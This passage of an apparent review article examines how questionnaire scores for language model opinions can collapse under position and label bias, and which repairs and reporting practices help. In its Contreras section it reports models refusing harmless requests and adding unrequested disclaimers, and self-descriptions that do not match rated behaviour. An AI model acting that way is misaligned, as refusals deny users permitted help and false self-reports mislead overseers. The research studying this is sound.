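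| Model | One order | Four rotations averaged | PriDe, 5% of items | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0; 35.8% | 6.1; 46.6% | 5.5; 40.2% | 11.2; 37.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 13.5; 45.8% | 3.0; 49.3% | 7.9; 46.4% | 5.7; 45.0% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 10.9; 48.7% | 5.2; 51.0% | 5.2; 49.1% | 7.9; 46.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.2; 24.7% | 4.3; 33.3% | 4.2; 27.0% | 12.6; 30.7% |

PriDe needed only 15% more computation than a single run, while averaging needed four times as much as a single run, but PriDe raised accuracy less. In Falcon-7B, it removed most of the bias, but accuracy was still barely above chance. Balanced use of the letters therefore does not show that the answers now depend on the questions.

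Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, explain why the two methods can have different effects. They split a common bias score into the share of questions on which the chosen text changes with the order (the flip rate) and how unevenly those changing answers are spread across the labels (the skew). With balanced orders, the score is exactly the product of the two. A question with a stable answer cannot contribute to the score, because its chosen text appears under each label once.

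Across 41 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, dividing out the preference reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Multiplying each option text's probabilities under an order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but some of those questions became stable only because the model consistently chose the same wrong option. Opinion items have no correct answer to check against, so a steadier answer after adjustment could still be unrelated to the model's view of the statement.

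#### Risks on a Likert questionnaire

Division can make random fluctuations look like answers. Suppose a model's preferences for 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05, and one item happens to give 0.05, 0.05, 0.795, 0.055 and 0.05. After division, 4 becomes the top answer with a normalised probability of 0.22. On the next item, a fluctuation of the same size might put 2 on top. The modal share would fall sharply even though the statements had no effect. The researcher should therefore repeat the checks with negated and obvious statements on the adjusted answers.

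*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) adapts PriDe to ordered labels by running ten calibration items in the natural order and its reverse. Unlike full rotations, these two orders would always pair the label 3 with "neither" on a five-step scale, so the estimated preference for 3 would include any real support for the neutral answer. Dividing by that estimate could then remove a view the model did express.

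The calibration items also need to resemble the questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy could drop slightly when they applied a preference estimated on one subject to a very different one, and they recommend making a new estimate in such cases. For a ten-item scale, 5% is half an item, so the researcher may as well rotate the answer options on all ten.

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates a model's position preference from prompts without any content, then moves the right answers away from the favoured positions. The second step is impossible with opinion items because they have no right answer. Content-free estimates could still replace the calibration items in PriDe, but Ok and colleagues note that they have sometimes made classification worse.

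### Weighted means, missing labels and reasoning

A probability-weighted mean needs no extra runs, and it can show which of two statements a model agrees with more, even when its most likely answer to both is 3. A preference for "3" still pulls the means towards the midpoint, so they are more reliable for ranking items than for judging how strongly the model agrees.

The differences between the means can also become too small to use. If a model gave the answer 3 as high a probability as the tuned Gemma-3-4B gave 17 in Ansari's random-number test, the other answers on a five-point scale could move the mean by less than 0.001. A researcher would need to show that such differences persist when the layout changes.

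Some commercial services return text without probabilities. *GYROval* describes reordering the options as the only workable repair for these services. But Zheng and colleagues estimated probabilities for GPT-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers and using their frequencies. This makes weighted means and PriDe possible, but it costs much more.

Removing the answer labels eliminates a preference for a symbol but leaves any preference for a position. Kandlinger and colleagues found that removing labels made tuned models' opinion answers more consistent. On knowledge tests, the effect on accuracy depended on the prompt. Averaged over 20 models, removing labels lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points when the prompt had no worked examples and raised it by 1.2 points when it had five.

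Jeong and colleagues report a much larger loss when they both removed the labels and shuffled the options. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, although removing the labels alone left it at 67.1% and shuffling alone at 64.6%. They conclude that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. But a model without shortcuts should still understand unlabelled text about as well as before, and 23.8% is slightly below chance. An error in matching the replies to the shuffled options seems at least as likely an explanation.

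Letting the model reason before it answers has mixed results. It greatly reduced Qwen3-1.7B's position bias in Li and colleagues' factual tests, but Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's label bias on MMLU only slightly, from 5.5 to 4.5. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* chose the first letter about 95% of the time even after reasoning, so the researchers scored them by adding up log-probabilities over four rotations. For surveys, Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently bring models' answers closer to people's.

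For a 300-item questionnaire with five options, the methods cost roughly the following:

| Method | Model runs | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual and reversed order | 600 | None |
| Five rotations | 1,500 | None |
| PriDe with 5% of the items | 360 | Probabilities of the labels |
| Probability-weighted mean | 300 | Probabilities of the labels |
| Labels removed | 300 | A reliable way to match replies to options |
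| Reasoning first | 300 | Much longer replies |

### What remained after adjustment in 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted models' answers to survey questions and found that they bore little resemblance to people's answers. The 25 multiple-choice questions came from the 2019 American Community Survey and covered subjects such as sex, health insurance, education, work and income. The 43 models, both base and tuned, ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers compared the models' probabilities for the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

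They first used the survey's own option order and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options. People's answers are spread much more evenly on some questions than on others. For example, people split almost evenly on sex, but most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each base model spread its probability about as evenly on one of these questions as on the other. Larger base models spread it more evenly than smaller ones, whatever the question.

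Label preferences explained much of this pattern. All the models favoured the option labelled A, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer almost always gave the same answer. Tuned models favoured A about as strongly as base models did. When the researchers randomised letters and positions separately for base models, the letter usually mattered more than the position.

One study tested whether small models favour A because it often starts English sentences. It replaced the label B with I, which starts sentences even more often, and the models then favoured I. Using labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the label preference but increased the position preference. Changing the labels may therefore replace one bias with another.

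The researchers then averaged each model's answers over all option orders, using at most 5,000 orders for long questions and 50 for OpenAI's models. The base models' answers became almost uniform on every question, regardless of model size. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly helped only in the larger models. GPT-4 matched people most closely, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

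A model that answers uniformly can still appear to represent a particular group. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, a model at 50 to 50 will look more like the first group, whatever the question asks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that almost every model seemed to best represent groups with evenly spread answers, both in the census data and in two sets of opinion surveys.

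#### Near-uniform answers and averaging

A model can have a content signal even when its average is almost uniform. Suppose the content of a yes-or-no question would give "No" a probability of 0.73, but the model also has a strong preference for the label A, worth 4 in logits. "No" then gets 0.99 when it is labelled A and 0.05 when it is labelled B. The average of the two is 0.52, which looks like indifference. Dividing out the preference would recover the 0.73.

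Zheng and colleagues also observed that averaging over orders made distributions much flatter on knowledge tests, so some of the uniformity in the smallest census models could come from the averaging. It cannot easily explain the uniformity in the larger base models, whose answers were often close to uniform before any averaging. In the census experiment, randomising the order did not produce human-like answers, but a researcher who wants to know whether a small model distinguishes the items should also try PriDe or average the log-probabilities.

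#### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that order and labels can dominate small models' answers. Rupprecht and colleagues found order effects in all nine tuned models they tested on the World Values Survey. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the undamaged Qwen3-0.6B still answered D 40% of the time. However, averaging made that model more accurate on knowledge tests, so its adjusted answers there were far from uniform. A small model can have a usable content signal for facts but little or none for survey items.

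Not all recent models seem to spread their answers almost evenly across the options. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6-sol, a large commercial model, play citizens answering policy questions with five to nine options. On a housing question, 98.8% of the simulated citizens put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real people.

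Shuffling the options did not help there either. On seven questions whose answers could be reduced to support for one of two positions, the average gap from the human population was 31 percentage points in the original order and 33 after shuffling. The older models' adjusted answers were too evenly spread to match people's, whereas GPT-6-sol's housing answers were too concentrated.

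## What can survey scores show about a model's opinions?

If no repair works, the score shows only which answer the model gives under one prompt. It cannot support the conclusions that researchers often draw from questionnaires: that a model holds a view, that two models hold different views, that further training changed a view, or that a model resembles a certain group of people.

### Conclusions that a collapsed score cannot support

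A model that answers 4 to every item will score 4.0 on ten statements in favour of a carbon tax, which looks like support for the tax. It would also score 4.0 for opposition if the ten statements were against the tax. The score therefore doesn't show that the model supports the tax. It also doesn't show that the model has no view, since a strong preference for the label "4" could be hiding one.

Comparisons between models fail for the same reason. If one model always answers 2 and another always answers 4, their mean scores differ by two points on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items but are equal on a balanced one, so the choice of items determines whether the models appear to disagree.

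Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, is especially easy to misread. Suppose a small model answers 3 to all ten items of a scale measuring trust in government, and after fine-tuning it answers 4 to all of them:

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Score before | Score after | Apparent change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
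| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

Training only changed which single answer the model gives to every item, so the apparent change in trust depends on how many items are reverse-keyed. Trust seems to rise by one point, a quarter of the scale's range, when no items are reverse-keyed, but seems to fall when eight are.

A very small change inside the model can cause this. In the additive model, suppose the preference is 2.0 for "3", 1.9 for "4" and 0 for the other options, and the statements add nothing. If fine-tuning raises the preference for "4" to 2.1, the most probable answer changes from 3 to 4 on every item, while the probability-weighted mean moves only from 3.33 to 3.39. Training on texts unrelated to government could plausibly cause a shift that small.

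Repeating the questionnaire doesn't reveal the problem, because a readout that always takes the most probable option would give the same two scores every time. Researchers can expose it by publishing separate means for the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before reverse scoring. Here both means rise from 3 to 4, whereas a real increase in trust would raise the forward-keyed mean and lower the reverse-keyed one. Researchers could also fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated texts and see whether the option it gives for every item changes too.

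A model that always gives the same answer can also resemble a human group. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compared models with political parties in seven European countries, using 239 statements from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Left-wing and centre parties tended to agree with the statements and right-wing parties to disagree, so a model that agreed with every statement would look more left-wing or centrist than right-wing.

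The researchers therefore analysed the models' agreements and disagreements separately. The disagreements are more informative because a model that tended to disagree whatever the statement would match right-wing parties. On statements that a model answered reliably, its disagreements still matched left-wing parties best, which a constant answer cannot explain.

Comparing a model with human groups can mislead even when the model's answers vary. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with US legislators and placed most of them among the moderates on a single left–right dimension. With a second dimension, the models were more liberal on civil rights and social justice than most Democratic members of Congress. Near-uniform answers after adjustment cause a further problem, as the census experiment showed, because they resemble the answers of whichever group has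 the most evenly spread ones.

### Do small models have stable opinions?

Small models' scores may collapse because the models have no stable opinions to report. Ceron and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this explanation. They distinguish a political bias, a reliable preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which also requires preferences to be consistent across related policies.

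The reliability tests used three paraphrases of every statement, a version containing "not", and a version that reversed the meaning without "not". They also swapped the order of the answer labels. Each model answered each prompt 30 times, and a statistically clear majority was required. A statement counted as reliable only if the model passed every test.

The table shows Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Ideally it would be near 1 for paraphrases and near −1 for the two kinds of reversal. The figures for people come from six students who answered 50 of the statements.

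| | Paraphrase | Reversed with "not" | Reversed without "not" | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| People | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | |

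On reversed statements, the two 7-billion-parameter models did no better than random. Their results on paraphrases show that this was not simple score collapse, because a model that said "agree" almost every time would have a kappa near zero in all three columns. These models seem to respond to the topic of a statement while largely missing which side it takes.

Few statements passed all the tests in the two smallest models, which had fewer than six reliable statements left on most policy issues. Base models gave no reliable answers. In a different task, judging whether to break a moral rule, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave the rule-breaking action a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, while larger and newer models usually favoured one action strongly. Models without stable views would also be likely to produce the high artifact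 shares seen in the personality experiment.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The reversed statements partly measure reading ability, because a model that cannot process "not" might still have a preference about the policy. The 7-billion-parameter models date from 2023, so newer models of the same size may do better.

In the experiment on party positions, reliability rose with model size, but even the largest models' answers did not show a consistent worldview. Their answers favored the typically left-wing positions of environmental protection and the welfare state, but also the typically right-wing position of law and order. They showed no clear position on immigration. Expecting uniformly left-wing or right-wing answers is a demanding standard, since a voter can support both a generous welfare state and strict policing without contradiction. The lack of a clear position within a single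 issue is stronger evidence against a worldview than a mix of left and right across issues.

Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, avoids the left–right standard by asking about specific disputes that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations and how the law should treat sex work. Each item puts two opposing stances at the ends of a five-point scale, so a single answer cannot support both, and the midpoint means indifference. Both large and small models were often incoherent. They rarely chose neutrality, and when they took a side, their positions were remarkably similar.

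This shows that large models still had the problem in 2026, but not that they are as incoherent as small ones. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) similarly reports that newer versions of models took stronger stances but were less consistent, so a decisive answer is poor evidence of a stable opinion.

### Does forced choice hide a model's views?

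A model might have stable tendencies that appear when it writes freely but not when it must choose an option. This argument began largely with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. When the prompt listed the four options without requiring a choice, every model often failed to pick one. Mistral-7B gave a valid answer to about three-quarters of the propositions, Llama-2-7B to 6.5%, and three of the four GPT models to none. Of 100 sampled invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

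When models didn't choose an answer, earlier researchers usually added a demand to the prompt, such as "You have to pick one of the four options". With such a demand, one version of Mistral-7B gave a valid answer every time. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model picks a side only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of its default position.

Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 were next asked to take a clear stance on the same propositions in free writing, such as a blog post. Mistral-7B mostly agreed with 23 of the propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free writing. GPT-3.5 did the same on 19. No proposition changed in the opposite direction.

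The answers changed only from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free writing. If free writing simply revealed hidden opinions, we would expect some to change the other way. A habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of disagreeing in essays. The researchers checked a sample of 200 free replies by hand and found that 79% disagreed with the proposition and 16% agreed, so free writing may have its own response bias.

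The changes also made both models look more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. This shift may partly result from the same habit, since agreeing with an item on this test moves the score in a political direction.

*IssueBench* (2025) offers better evidence that models have default stances. It uses realistic requests for writing help that do not tell the model to take a side. Every model tested had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning at least half of its responses took the same stance. Most of these issues divide the public, so the models cannot simply have been repeating a consensus.

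#### Comparing questionnaires with ordinary replies

Song and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores match the replies a model is likely to give ordinary users. They took 104 real questions, such as requests for advice, each with five possible replies. Human raters had previously said how closely each reply matched their own thinking, so the researchers could link replies to values and personality traits. The team then calculated the probability of each reply in eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits.

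Models' scores on two questionnaires about the same subject had average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The average correlations between questionnaire scores and the models' replies were about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for personality. For the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, the two value questionnaires had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, but only 0.10 and 0.24 with its replies. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so poorly matched materials do not fully explain the weak correlations in models.

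The wording of the items explains part of the gap. "Has a forgiving nature" practically names the trait of agreeableness, so a model can give all agreeableness items similar answers by recognising what they measure. Song and colleagues rewrote the personality items to hide such cues. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the trait that an item measured explained 24% of the variation in a model's answers, down from 49%. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain.

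A comparison of base and instruction-tuned models shows that a claim about the effects of training can be wrong even when the survey scores behind it have not collapsed. In four pairs of models, tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially desirable values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the probability of replies expressing those values rose in only seven and fell in five. Tuning did change the models' replies, in ways the questionnaire did not show.

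These results give good reason to doubt that questionnaires describe a model's everyday replies. They are weaker evidence that models have stable hidden values, because the probabilities of replies linked to the same value were no more alike than those of randomly grouped replies. The researchers also used a fixed set of replies, so they did not measure everything the models might write.

### What does a well-designed questionnaire measure?

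Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong topics for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Most were five-point Likert items, and about half of those were reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations.

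Every model gave at least two different answers to each item across its runs. This is weak evidence against near-collapse, since a model could do so while answering 3 in 29 of its 30 runs on every item. The pattern of answers across models is stronger evidence. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, found five groups in one half of the runs: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras found the same groups in the other half. If each model had merely repeated one number, all the items would have ranked the models in the same order, and there would have been only one group.

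The scores were also highly reliable by the usual standards, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.93 and 0.97. The questionnaire therefore measured real differences in how models describe themselves. However, these results come from a mixed group of models and don't show how well the questionnaire works for small ones.

To see whether the descriptions were accurate, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models:

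| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55, so unreliable raters cannot explain the average correlation of 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, though its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Guardedness was the most striking failure. Raters agreed most about which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions did not predict their ratings.

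The format also mattered. Contreras wrote additional items that describe a scenario and offer four courses of action. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on Likert items about the same behaviours. Good reliability within one format therefore does not guarantee similar results in another.

There is thus a strong case for using well-designed questionnaires to study how a model describes itself, but a much weaker one for using them to predict its behaviour. The items concern conversational habits, not political opinions, so the gap between self-description and behaviour could be larger or smaller for opinions.

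### What evidence would separate these explanations?

The three explanations make different predictions about the same model:

| Test | No stable view | A view that forced choice misses | A working questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated items in several layouts | Answers constant or unrelated to meaning | Answers constant or unrelated to meaning | Answers reverse |
| Free writing on the issue in many settings | Stance changes between prompts | Stance stays the same | Stance stays the same |
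| Questionnaire compared with free writing | No relation | Little relation, or opposite sides | Same side |

Mistral-7B partly fits the middle column. In the Political Compass experiment, its free-written answers never contradicted each other on 52 of the 62 propositions, but its multiple-choice answers often took the opposite side. A habit of disagreeing in essays could produce the same consistency, so researchers should also ask for essays on the negated propositions. A model with a real view would mostly agree with the negation of anything it had rejected.

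Survey scores may show more about a model's opinions on some issues than on others. Röttger and colleagues found that contradictory answers across paraphrases were concentrated on certain propositions, while the models answered others the same way every time. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many of a model's answers are stable than whether it has opinions at all.

Yes-or-no questions can separate a model's habit of answering "yes" or "no" from its view of a claim, as forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items do, if "yes" endorses the claim in one version and "no" endorses it in the other. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) used this method in several languages and found an average bias of 11 points towards "no" on plain questions. On negative questions, the bias changed direction in 19 of 48 combinations of model and language. Researchers therefore cannot safely use the bias measured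 on one kind of question to correct answers to another.

Refusals need to be counted separately because they can make a model look consistent. *VAL-Bench* (2025) presented controversial issues from opposing sides and found that Anthropic's Claude models were almost four times as consistent as OpenAI's GPT models, with much of the variation due to refusals. A model that refuses both versions has not shown a stable view. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) deals with this by letting models decline explicitly and analysing avoidance separately from political lean.

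A model's stance can also shift systematically with the political wording of a question. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" while asking the same policy question. The change reversed the model's side in 16.9% of comparisons for seven open models and 4.2% for three commercial ones. In both multiple-choice and free-text answers, the models generally moved towards the politics the new term suggested. The terms are not exact synonyms, and people react to such wording too. Even so, a model that adapts to its user has no single position for a questionnaire to measure, so a researcher would have to describe how its position changes with the user.

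### What should a report on model opinions disclose?

Readers often cannot check published claims about models' politics. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that eight did not report their generation settings, such as how much randomness they allowed. Only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt, and many of the studies that forced a choice did not share the exact wording. A checkable report would contain at least the following:

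| Disclosure | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the system message, answer options and any prefill | Whether the wording pushed the model towards an answer |
| Chat template and exact model version | Whether the model received its messages in the right form |
| Readout, sampling settings, and valid mass or the share of unusable replies | Whether the recorded answers are ones the model would give |
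| Counts of each raw answer, separately for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | Whether the score collapsed or reflects a habit of agreeing |
| Every prompt variant tried, with its result | Whether the finding depends on one prompt |
| Runs excluded, the rule for excluding them and when the researchers set it | Whether the exclusions produced the finding |

The answer counts are the most informative figures and take up only one line per run. In the fine-tuning example, the counts for options 1 to 5 would be 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 before training and 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 afterwards. Readers could tell from these counts that the one-point rise was not evidence of greater trust. Most of the other figures come from the detection steps described earlier.

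Contreras shows that such reporting is practical even in a large study. The paper gives the number of responses (258,097) and the share that the software could read (99.96%). Contreras registered the plan before collecting data, listed every later departure from it, and published the code and responses. The plan included rules for excluding models, and the paper usefully reports that no model met them.

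Röttger and colleagues also recommend limiting claims to the conditions tested. For example, another researcher can repeat the test behind "This model agreed with 40 of 62 propositions under each of five listed prompts, and reversed its answer on 35 of those 40 when they were negated," whereas "This model is left-wing" is hard to check.
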